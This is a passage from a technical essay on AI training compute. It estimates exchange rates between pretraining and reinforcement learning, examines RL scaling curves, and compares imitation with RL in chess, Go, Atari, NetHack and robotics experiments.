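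The argument also doesn't apply to Ord's table. A question in MATH Level 5 is the same size whichever model answers it, so a model that spends 30 times as many tokens on it has become more expensive relative to a person. By Greenblatt's own definition, most of the gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet was inference scaling. His point applies to measures in which the tasks grow, such as time horizons. For those, a fixed fraction of human cost is a better budget than a fixed number of tokens, which would be unfair to the newer model because larger programs take more tokens to write.

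The number of tokens needed for a fixed task has also been falling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, though its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about 3-fold. Some of the gain that seemed to require long reasoning in early 2025 was thus available with much shorter reasoning by the end of the year, and a CEG for reasoning training at a fixed number of tokens would be higher for the later model.

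## Does the exchange rate between pretraining and RL hold at larger scales?

A compute-equivalent gain measures what a whole stage of RL was worth for one model. Forecasters often want to apply it to a later model with ten times as much pretraining or RL, but the exchange rate probably changes at that scale. In published experiments, the value of extra RL depends on how much RL the model has already had and on how good its base model is, and both change as budgets grow.

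### A rate that applies at one point

The exchange rate is the amount of pretraining compute that gives the same gain as one more unit of RL compute. If a model's score $S$ depends on its pretraining compute $C_P$ and its RL compute $C_R$, the rate is a ratio of marginal returns:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\partial S/\partial C_R}{\partial S/\partial C_P}$$

A rate of 6 means an extra FLOP of RL improves the score as much as six extra FLOP of pretraining. To estimate the rate, a developer would have to train three models: the original, one with slightly more pretraining, and one with slightly more RL.

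Suppose that, near M's current budgets, its index score rises by $b_P = 10$ points for each tenfold increase in pretraining and by $b_R = 5$ points for each tenfold increase in RL. The derivative of $b\log_{10}C$ is $b/(C\ln 10)$, so

$$\varepsilon = \frac{b_R}{b_P}\times\frac{C_P}{C_R}$$

M used about 12 times as much compute for pretraining as for RL, which gives an exchange rate of about 6. If its developer scaled up RL until the two were equal, the rate would fall to 0.5, even with both slopes unchanged. Valuing all the added RL at the original rate of 6 would overstate its value by about a factor of two.

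M's CEG of 32 means that $5.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of RL improved M as much as about $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP of extra pretraining would have, an average rate of 360 to one over the whole stage. The average is much higher than the marginal rate of 6 because each FLOP of RL replaces far more pretraining early in a run than at the end.

The marginal rate also determines the best way to divide a fixed number of operations. A developer should shift compute from pretraining to RL as long as the rate is above 1, and stop when it reaches 1. With the slopes above, that happens when RL takes a third of the total. (A developer who pays for chips by the hour should stop sooner, at a rate of about 2, because M's RL takes twice as much machine time per operation.)

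The slopes have stayed fixed so far, but they may also change with scale. A single multiplier for RL, such as "worth 3 times the compute", holds at every scale only if the score curves with and without RL are parallel when plotted against the logarithm of compute. In the next example, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 10 points without RL and 15 points with it.

| Pretraining compute | Score without RL | Score with RL | Compute needed to match it without RL | Multiplier |
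|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 30 | 34.8 | $3 \times 10^{22}$ | 3 |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 40 | 49.8 | $9.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 9.5 |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 50 | 64.8 | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 30 |

If the slopes are $b$ without RL and $b'$ with it, the multiplier grows as $C^{\,b'/b-1}$, which here is the square root of compute. A developer who measured the gain on the smallest model and assumed the same gain for the largest would underestimate effective compute tenfold. If RL made the curve shallower, the developer would overestimate it.

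### How much of pretraining's progress depends on scale

The most careful measurements of this effect come from pretraining. For a revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues replaced the components of a small modern transformer one at a time with older alternatives, such as a different activation function, position encoding or optimizer, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains from the newer components also overlapped. Together with the switch from the LSTM, these components made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7.

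Next they trained models of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. A transformer without the post-2017 components improved with compute at almost the same rate as the modern one, so those components seem to help about as much at any scale. The LSTM again fell further behind with scale. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it.

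Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between parameters and data contributed a factor of 3.7, because the rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020 was nearly as good as Hoffmann's at small sizes but worse at large ones. Improvements that don't depend on scale contributed a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain depends on scale. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

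The extrapolation covers about four orders of magnitude, so a small error in the LSTM's slope would change the multipliers a lot. The revised gap between the LSTM and the transformer is also much smaller than a straight extrapolation of the first version's figures implied. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the logarithmic gain.

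Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the reference recipe. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year with the same method and a growing budget. The efficiency factor grows by 63% a year if the reference is an LSTM, but stays at 2 if the reference is a transformer without experts, so the growth rate is zero. RL could produce the same discrepancy. If RL is more valuable on larger base models, a developer who repeats one RL recipe on ever larger models will seem to make rapid progress relative to a reference that only predicts text, but none relative to last year's recipe.

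Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* disputes the constant factor of 2 for mixtures of experts. It cites two papers, one that found a 7-fold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$. Both found that the gain increases with compute. The two figures don't agree, but they suggest that Gundlach and colleagues underestimated how much progress depends on scale.

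Forethought, a research organization, also thinks RL with verifiable rewards is probably scale-dependent, partly because small models succeed too rarely to learn much and tend to level off lower. This seems likely, but nobody has published a curve of RL's CEG against compute. Forethought says one would be hard to produce because RL comes after many choices about data and earlier training, any of which could affect the result. Much of RL's value may also lie in tasks unlike those in training, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

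A rate of progress observed while compute budgets were growing may therefore not continue if they stop growing. Forethought estimates, from the first version of Gundlach's figures, that the compute needed for a given loss would have halved about every 13 months if budgets had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP, compared with about 7 months as budgets actually grew. Nearly all of the progress at the fixed budget came from the transformer. If progress does slow when budgets stop growing, a legal cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than the usual estimates imply.

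### The shape of the RL curve

To find out how performance grows with RL compute for a fixed base model, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a curve that levels off:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R$ is the average pass rate on held-out problems, $R_0$ is the rate before RL, and $A$ is the rate the model approaches with unlimited RL. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets how sharply the curve rises around that point.

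In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours. They then continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the later results were close to the curve's predictions.

If $x$ is the share of the possible gain that a model has already made, the gain from a further tenfold increase in RL, judged by the slope at that point, is

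$$\frac{dR}{d\log_{10}C} = B\ln(10)\,(A-R_0)\,x(1-x)$$

The slope of the RL performance curve is highest halfway up. It has dropped to 36% of that peak by 90% of the way up, and it reaches zero at the ceiling. The exchange rate then also reaches zero on the problems the curve measures, so no fixed multiplier can describe an RL run from beginning to end.

The ceiling depends on the recipe. In one early comparison, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones, so an exchange rate measured on a small budget may not hold on a larger one. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) adds that the best way to divide a fixed RL budget among rollouts, updates and grading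 depends on what developers measure.

A stronger base model also changes the curve. When Khatri and colleagues applied their recipe to Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture of experts, Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher ceiling. The two models differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

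It is hard to tell from a short run whether RL will level off within a realistic budget. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) compared the saturating curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, using two RL runs on Qwen3-14B, an open model. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. When the runs continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the one on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

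Doubling the compute does little to show whether the pass rate follows a straight line or a curve that levels off at a ceiling. For example, suppose a model's pass rate was 20% before RL and has a ceiling of 60%, with $B = 1$, and the model is now halfway between the two. Suppose also that the straight line has the same slope as the curve at that point.

| RL compute | Straight line | Saturating curve |
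|---|---|---|
| Now | 40% | 40% |
| 2 times as much | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| 10 times as much | 63% | 56% |
| 100 times as much | 86% | 60% |

The choice of performance measure matters here too. In experiments with games at Google DeepMind, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found that an agent's Elo rating, which is based on how often it outscores other agents, grew linearly with the logarithm of compute. They could extrapolate the Elo rating to much larger runs, but could not do the same with the agent's average score. When a curve levels off, the choice of measure may therefore be as much the reason as the training.

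### Ord's estimate for frontier models

Toby Ord tried to estimate the exchange rate for OpenAI's models in his October 2025 essay on how well RL scales. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. A 100-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%, so the gain from RL compute was about half as large.

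Ord compared RL with pretraining using two earlier estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Matching that increase in inference compute would take a million-fold increase in RL compute, so a million-fold increase in RL compute is worth about as much as a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute. That 100-fold increase is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4.

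In the notation above, Ord's figures make $b_R/b_P$ one third, so each tenfold increase in RL compute is worth a 2.2-fold increase in pretraining compute. This holds at any starting point, but the extra compute needed for a tenfold increase in RL grows with the amount already used.

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Exchange rate | Increase in total compute from tenfold more RL |
|---|---|---|
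| 1% | 33 | 1.1-fold |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.8-fold |
| 100% | 0.33 | 5.5-fold |

This is why Ord thought that RL had improved models with little extra compute but would soon need much more. He guessed that the step from o1 to o3 raised total training compute by only about a tenth. But a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining, so another tenfold increase in RL would greatly raise the total.

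Ord's figures are consistent with continued use of RL. With a slope ratio of one third, the exchange rate reaches 1 when RL takes a quarter of total compute. A developer who keeps to that split would increase compute for both stages together.

Some readers rejected Ord's premise that pretraining had stalled. One pointed out that GPT-4.5, with ten times the compute of GPT-4, scored about ten times as high on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. Ord replied that GPT-4.5 had still seemed a smaller advance than earlier models. The rapid fall in OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining loss during 2026 suggests that the readers were right and that Ord's broader forecast of slower progress was too pessimistic. It doesn't affect his estimate of RL's slope.

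A different objection is that the curve might keep rising if developers trained models on much longer reasoning, which chips with more memory would allow. RL in 2025 mostly trained reasoning of 20,000 to 50,000 tokens, although models could already accept up to a million. Khatri and colleagues found a higher ceiling with longer answers, which gives the objection some support.

The evidence for the estimate is also weak. The slopes come from one competition and from charts without numbers on the compute axis. At least one of the two estimates linking inference to training came from programs that play board games. The o1 chart describes RL on one base model, and the comparison with Llama 4 Scout suggests a better base model could have a different curve. The ratio of one third is best treated as a rough figure for 2024 and 2025.

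### Varying both stages in chess

Measuring the exchange rate properly requires many runs with different amounts of both pretraining and RL. That would be far too expensive with frontier models, so Jingyan Shen, Ang Li and colleagues used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They wrote each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the moves in games between people on Lichess. The training runs ranged from about 200 million to 52 billion tokens.

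The imitation stage used 33,000 chess puzzles. A pretrained model proposed several ways the game could continue, and each demonstration listed these lines of play before giving the best one. The RL stage used 62,300 puzzles, and a model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

Shen and colleagues ran RL on models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, starting from different points in pretraining, for 36 runs in all. They counted $10N$ FLOP per rollout token, compared with $8N$ for M, because they also ran a frozen copy of the model to keep training from drifting too far. They summarised the results in a joint law:

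$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C_R}{10^{20}}\right)$$

$R$ is the share of medium-hard puzzles that a model solves in one attempt. The first term is its score after $10^{20}$ FLOP of RL, which depends only on the pretraining loss $L$. The second term adds or subtracts points for more or less RL, and $g$ is the gain from each tenfold increase. The two functions are

$$f(L) = \gamma_f + \alpha_f e^{-\beta_f L}, \qquad g(N,T) = \alpha_g + \beta_g\log_{10}T + \gamma_g\log_{10}N$$

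where $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, and the Greek letters are constants fitted to the runs.

On the fitted curves, a model with a pretraining loss of 0.55 solves about 6% of the puzzles before RL and 14% after $10^{20}$ FLOP of RL. With a loss of 0.50, the figures are about 10% and 24%. Better pretraining therefore raises both the solve rate before RL and the gain from RL.

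The function $g$ shows that the RL curves aren't parallel. When Shen and colleagues refitted the law, leaving out one model size each time, a tenfold increase in pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from every tenfold increase in RL, and a tenfold increase in parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points. An exchange rate measured on a lightly pretrained model would therefore undervalue RL on a heavily pretrained one of the same size and loss.

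### The best split of a fixed budget

Shen and colleagues could use the joint law and a scaling law for pretraining loss to predict the result of any combination of model size, pretraining and RL. They compared about 400 ways of splitting compute between pretraining and RL for each of 13 model sizes at each of 260 total budgets between $10^{17}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOP. The predicted best share for RL rose from about 20% at the budget where a model with 50 million parameters became the best choice to about 28% at the budget where one with 680 million did.

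The actual runs showed the same trend. In the best runs of the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With a small budget, extra RL couldn't make up for the weaker base model that resulted from starting RL early. With a larger budget, pretraining had already brought most of its benefit, so additional compute improved results more when used for RL.

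The exchange rate is 1 at the best split. If a developer kept RL at 20% of the compute budget as the budget grew, the rate would rise above 1, so in these experiments RL gained value relative to pretraining at larger scales. The exact shares matter less, because quite different splits are predicted to score almost as well as the best one. But RL's share rose with the budget across the whole range of near-best splits, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

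The trend also depends on scoring models on a single attempt. When models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, RL helped less, and extra pretraining was often the better use of compute.

The shares are close to the 25% that follows from Ord's figures for OpenAI's models. This may well be a coincidence, since Ord's ratio came from a chain of rough estimates and the chess models are tiny. But the agreement makes it less surprising that developers kept expanding RL after the gains that took the least compute were gone.

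### Why the chess result may not transfer

The largest budget in the chess calculation is $10^{21}$ FLOP, and M used more than 6,000 times that. Even a much smaller extrapolation increased the errors. When Shen and colleagues predicted the results for 680 million parameters from smaller models only, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 when they left out any other size.

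In the law, RL's gains also follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which can't continue forever. On easy puzzles, the strongest models were already levelling off. Only the runs with 20-million-parameter models were long enough to estimate a ceiling, which was higher for models with a lower pretraining loss.

Chess also differs from language in ways that could shift the balance between pretraining and RL. A program can check every answer, and the model needs no knowledge of the world. Pretraining loss fell much faster with extra data than it does for text, with an exponent of 0.68 compared with about 0.28, so there is no reason to expect the same best split. Shen and colleagues also disclosed a flaw in their fine-tuning setup that held back the smaller models most and may have distorted the comparison across sizes.

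The main evidence that the pattern extends beyond chess comes from a language model with 1 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues pretrained it on mathematical text and started RL from 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Lower loss again predicted a better score after RL, and the RL curve was steeper after more pretraining. This supports the form of the law, but it doesn't show how the best split between pretraining and RL changes with the compute budget, because the study used only one model size and didn't compare splits.

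*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) gives a different answer about the split, using a theoretical model that simplifies all three kinds of training enough to analyse them with equations. In the model, pretraining finds the useful directions in unlabelled data. A single-layer network then learns to make a series of yes-or-no decisions. In the imitation stage, it trains on a label for every decision, though some labels are wrong. In the RL stage, it gets a reward only if every decision in the series is right.

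With six decisions, a network that guesses at random earns a reward once in 64 attempts, while one that gets each decision right 90% of the time earns it in 53% of attempts. RL alone therefore starts very slowly, and some imitation training beforehand gets it past this slow stage. Patel and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics.

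The best split among all three stages gave pretraining the most compute, while RL's share first rose with the budget and then fell. It fell partly because, in this model, longer imitation also improves the level that RL eventually reaches, so imitation becomes a better use of a large budget. With noisier labels, the best split gave RL a larger share.

The model is too simple to predict shares for real systems, because it holds fixed what the network learned in pretraining and leaves out the resources needed to obtain demonstrations. But it does suggest that a larger budget might be better spent on more demonstrations than on more RL. The chess experiment couldn't have detected this, because Shen and colleagues used the same imitation recipe for every model.

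## What do tasks show that can be learned by imitation or by RL alone?

In a language model, RL comes on top of pretraining, so it is hard to say what either would achieve alone. Games and robots let researchers separate them. They can train one network only to copy an expert and another only by trial and error, then compare the two on the same measure, the return, which is the total reward an agent collects in one game. The main results on games date from 2017 to 2023, and one of them is a version of effective compute that doesn't use loss.

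### Scoring a player by the compute needed to match it

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) found that return need not rise smoothly with compute. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 more for finishing the level. Reaching an average of 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but reaching 15 or 20 takes little additional skill, so equal gains in return can require very different amounts of learning.

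Their solution was to use compute itself as the score. They trained a family of networks of different sizes with one RL method and recorded the best average return at each compute budget. The intrinsic performance of a player $\pi$ is the least compute with which any network in the family matches its return:

$$I(\pi) = \min\{C : \max_N R_{\text{RL}}(N,C) \ge R(\pi)\}$$

Here $R(\pi)$ is the player's average return, and $R_{\text{RL}}(N,C)$ is the average return of a network with $N$ parameters after $C$ FLOP of RL.

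Intrinsic performance is effective compute with RL as the reference recipe and return as the measure of performance. It doesn't require a loss because it depends only on how players rank by return. Rescaling returns, even unevenly, would leave every player's intrinsic performance unchanged as long as the ranking stayed the same.

The definition also applies to players that didn't learn by RL, so it can convert imitation into RL compute. The next table uses invented numbers for a game in which the expert averages 20 points.

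| Average return | Compute needed by imitation | Compute needed by RL | RL FLOP per FLOP of imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10^{14}$ | $10^{16}$ | 100 |
| 15 | $10^{15}$ | $3 \times 10^{16}$ | 30 |
| 19 | $10^{17}$ | $10^{17}$ | 1 |
| 25 | Never gets there | $10^{18}$ | None |

Even in this simple case, no single factor converts imitation compute into RL compute. Imitation takes much less compute than RL at beginner level, but it loses this advantage close to the expert's level. Above that level, no amount of imitation compute is equivalent to the RL compute, so the RL agent with 25 points has no imitation counterpart.

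With intrinsic performance in place of loss, Hilton and colleagues fitted a law much like the one for language models:

$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{E^{\delta}}$$

$E$ is the number of steps of play, and the other symbols apart from $N$ are fitted constants. The law fitted StarPilot and two similar games, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits, once the earliest part of training was excluded. Part of this regularity follows from the definition of intrinsic performance, which equals compute for the most efficient networks. The empirical finding is that network size and practice trade off in the same regular way as parameters and text do.

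The unit isn't comparable across games. For efficient training, a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the simplest version of the digit task, so $10^{17}$ FLOP corresponds to a very different level of mastery in each. These counts also exclude the compute used to run the game. Hilton and colleagues show how to add it by treating the game as $N_e$ extra parameters, which makes the total proportional to $(N+N_e)E$. With a small network and an elaborate simulator, most of the compute would go to the simulator.

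As Zheng and colleagues point out, intrinsic performance by definition can't forecast how well a larger run will play, because it only relabels returns that the model family has already reached. Forecasting requires a score that happens to scale smoothly. In CoinRun, where an agent either reaches a coin or fails, the ratio of failures to successes works well. Ten times the compute cut this ratio about 2.5-fold in the easy version and 3-fold in the hard one.

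The Elo rating that Zheng and colleagues used is more general. In the game Craftax, their law predicted a rating of 2,267 for a run of $10^{19}$ FLOP, and the agent reached 2,186. But a rating only measures an agent relative to the others in the comparison, so it can't replace a measure that people outside the experiment understand.

### How far imitation gets

Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues did the corresponding work for imitation in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023). They trained networks to predict an expert's next action in eight Atari games and in NetHack, a dungeon game with long-term consequences and much hidden information. The Atari experts were agents trained by RL. For NetHack, they collected about 55 billion examples from AutoAscend, a program of hand-written rules. Training budgets ranged from $10^{14}$ to $5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP.

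Prediction loss fell smoothly with compute, and the return of the best network at each budget followed

$$R(C) = \frac{1}{a\,C^{\gamma} + b}$$

with a negative $\gamma$, so the return levels off at $1/b$ when $b$ is positive. Lower loss went with higher return in every game. Loss was a good guide to ability here, unlike in the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3, but all these networks had learned from one kind of training, and within each game from one expert.

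In the Atari games, return stopped rising once it reached the expert's average. In NetHack, the best imitator scored 7,784 with one type of character, well above the previous best of 4,504 for methods that learned only from recorded games. AutoAscend averaged 17,274, and the fitted curve levels off well below that. Part of the reason may be that AutoAscend keeps track of events from far back in the game. Giving the network a longer history reduced its loss, up to about 4,096 steps. Another group's system, which added RL to imitation, reached 10,588.

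A reference recipe based on imitation therefore has a ceiling, which may be lower than the demonstrator's own level. The compute figures also exclude the demonstrator, which matters most in Atari, where it had to learn by RL first. (When Tuyls and colleagues write of "effective" FLOP, they mean something else: the operations in the part of the network that they scaled.)

In a smaller test of RL on NetHack, return again varied smoothly with FLOP. The imitation and RL curves could in principle give an exchange rate between the two methods in one game, but one RL run for each combination of model size and budget is too few to establish it.

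### Predicting human moves or winning

The best-known direct comparison comes from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), which describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely from games against itself. Its network takes a board position and estimates the probability of each move and the likely winner. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. The network is then trained to predict the search's choices and the actual winner of the game.

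For comparison, they trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. They tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on, and compared how well each played when using search.

| Yardstick | Learned from human games | Learned from self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner of professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
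| Playing strength | Weaker | Stronger within 24 hours of training |

(One sentence in the manuscript gives the result for predicting winners the other way round, but the paper's own table of errors has the figures above.)

The self-taught network has less effective compute than the human-trained one when measured by how accurately it predicts human moves, but more when measured by playing strength. Its lower prediction accuracy is hardly a defect if it has found better moves. Loss on human text has the same weakness as a measure, since it penalises a model for departing from what people would write, even when the model writes something better.

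Playing strength isn't a neutral measure either, because self-play rewards winning. It is preferable because people want a Go program to win. The measure should therefore depend on the system's purpose, even if it may then favour the method that trains for that purpose directly. Choosing a measure is easy in Go because everyone agrees on what winning means.

The experiment used the same network design throughout but different amounts of compute. Over three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the searches took about 1.6 trillion network evaluations, while the learning step covered 1.4 billion positions. On that estimate, generating the games used over 300 times as many operations as learning from them, whereas in model M learning takes three times as many as generation. The human-trained network needed no self-play, so its training took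 far less compute. Search also accounts for much of the playing strength. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

### Robots that copy first and practise later

Recent robotics papers mostly study how much RL adds to imitation. *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li et al., 2026) trained a humanoid robot in simulation to walk up to a bowl and pick it up. A scripted controller with full knowledge of the simulation generated 150,000 demonstrations in only about 40 GPU-hours. In the RL stage, the robot tried each task eight times from the same starting point and received a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The paper later repeated the process with many kinds of object.

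| Task | Demonstrations | Success after imitation | Success after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 5,000 | 40% | 42% at best |
| Bowl | 50,000 | 67% | Not reported |
| Bowl | 150,000 | 67% | 83% |
| Many objects | 350,000 | 40% | 62% |

Increasing the demonstrations from 50,000 to 150,000 gained nothing, although the earlier trend would have added about 13 points. With 100 test scenes, that shortfall is about twice the standard error, so the plateau is probably real. A plausible cause is that the controller switches from walking to reaching based on information the robot can't see, which more demonstrations don't reveal. If so, no amount of imitation compute would match the 83%, at least with this demonstrator. On a real robot, success rose from 56.7% to 73.3%, but with 30 trials each, that gain could be due to chance.

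Rayyan and colleagues attribute the failed run from 5,000 demonstrations to a weak start, which left too many tasks without a single success. The weak start can't fully explain the failure, because the many-object robot also started at 40% and gained 22 points. That robot had trained on far more demonstrations and practised on twice as many tasks per update. The success rate before RL therefore doesn't fully predict how much RL will add.

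In an earlier comparison, *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an existing robot model, OpenVLA, to put objects into containers. RL took about 42 hours on one A100 chip. After about 0.4 million steps of practice, it overtook the best imitation run, which had 16,000 demonstrations. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduced the training and reports success rates of about 94% for RL and 78% for imitation in familiar conditions, and 75% and 55% in unfamiliar ones.

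RL's advantage over imitation depended on what was new. RL helped a lot when objects or the robot started in new positions, and less with new objects and instructions. It did about as well as imitation with new backgrounds and textures. A compute-equivalent gain would likewise range from large to roughly 1.

A robot can also imitate its own successful attempts. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, compared this with methods that learn to estimate how promising each action is. Both approaches generalized to tasks outside the training set when the training tasks were varied enough, but the methods with learned estimates generalized much better. RL's advantage therefore doesn't come only from fresh experience, since the self-imitating robots got that too.

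### What fails when RL starts from a pretrained model

These robot experiments resemble language-model training because the RL stage starts with a model that already has some ability. OpenVLA contains a language model with 7 billion parameters. At the chip's rated speed, 42 hours on an A100 come to at most $5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain that language model.

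The idea of scoring a model by the compute needed to match it also applies to language models, as does the warning that an imitation curve may level off, but the reference recipe does not. In Go, one side wins every game however badly both play, so RL can start from random moves. A language model with random parameters would almost never earn a reward. If a correct answer needs ten particular tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance of producing it at random is one in $10^{50}$. Even the 2026 chess study began RL only after pretraining and imitation.

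Measuring intrinsic performance for a language model would therefore require RL runs from a stated base model, and the unit would change with that model. FetchMan shows how much the starting point could matter, since RL reached 83% from one and barely improved from another. Hilton and colleagues estimated that their Dota 2 agents needed 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person, but thought the gap would be smaller for agents that had already learned useful representations through pretraining.

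The expected ceiling on imitation is also less clear for language. Each Atari imitator learned from one expert, so its expected ceiling was that expert's average score. Millions of people of very different ability wrote the text on the web, so no one person's score is the ceiling for a model that learns to predict it.

A shared starting point complicates the compute axis as well. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with RL from the same checkpoint, using

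$$X_{\text{SFT}} = 6N(D_{\text{init}} + D_{\text{SFT}}), \qquad X_{\text{RL}} = 6N(D_{\text{init}} + D_{\text{RL}}) + 2N D_{\text{buffer}}$$

where $D_{\text{init}}$ is the number of tokens behind the checkpoint, $D_{\text{SFT}}$ and $D_{\text{RL}}$ are the tokens that each method then trains on, and $D_{\text{buffer}}$ is the number generated during RL. If $D_{\text{init}}$ included all of M's pretraining, a version of M with only imitation added and a version with only RL added would differ by 8.5% in total compute, although M's RL used about 850 times as many operations as its imitation. The total is the right figure for what it takes to build each model from nothing. A developer who already has the base model and is choosing between more demonstrations and more RL should leave the shared term out.

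## Where do imitation, self-supervised prediction and RL overlap?

Model M's budget has separate rows for prediction, imitation and RL, but many current methods fit two of them. For example, a model can learn from its own answers using the imitation formula, or receive rewards for predicting web text. Counting this work in a different row changes RL's share of the compute, even though the model is the same.

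### Pretraining as imitation of writers

Next-token prediction and supervised fine-tuning share a loss and differ mainly in their data. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) equates fine-tuning with behaviour cloning, the robotics term for training a network to take the action an expert took in the same situation. Pretraining also fits this description if we treat the text so far as the situation and the writer's next token as the action. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did".

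Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also regards pretraining as imitation, but argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that it has no close human counterpart. When a model sees in training that the next letter is "a", it becomes more likely to write "a" in that context. A person who hears a sentence may learn to predict the sounds, but speaking requires commands to the mouth, and predicted sounds don't translate simply into those commands. People also imitate only when something motivates them to, whereas a base model copies what it reads without any such motive. For example, someone might take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does.

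Prediction and imitation coincide for text because a language model's observations and its possible actions are both tokens, but they don't coincide for self-supervised learning in general. Predicting the next frame of a video is also self-supervised, but a frame isn't an action that a robot can take, so a model that predicts video hasn't yet imitated anyone.

Byrnes says that 99% of the explanation for a language model's skilled output is that people would write something similar in similar circumstances. In his partly invented example, the chance of producing a difficult proof is $10^{-50}$ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RL from human or AI feedback, and 30% after RL with verifiable rewards. Pretraining accounts for about 95% of the rise on a logarithmic scale, but almost none of it in percentage points. Byrnes also notes that models don't always generalise as people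 do, that training text includes fiction and data dumps, and that the claim could stop being true if RL grows enough. The last caveat is serious because Cursor has reported using more compute for post-training than for pretraining.

### RL as imitation of the model's own successes

The link between RL and imitation is less obvious, but it is exact when the reward is 0 or 1. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a task $x$ correctly, so that its expected reward $J$ equals $p$. Without a baseline, the policy gradient is

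$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Wrong answers drop out of the sum because their reward is 0. For a correct answer, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/p$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ given that it succeeds. Multiplying and dividing by $p$ gives

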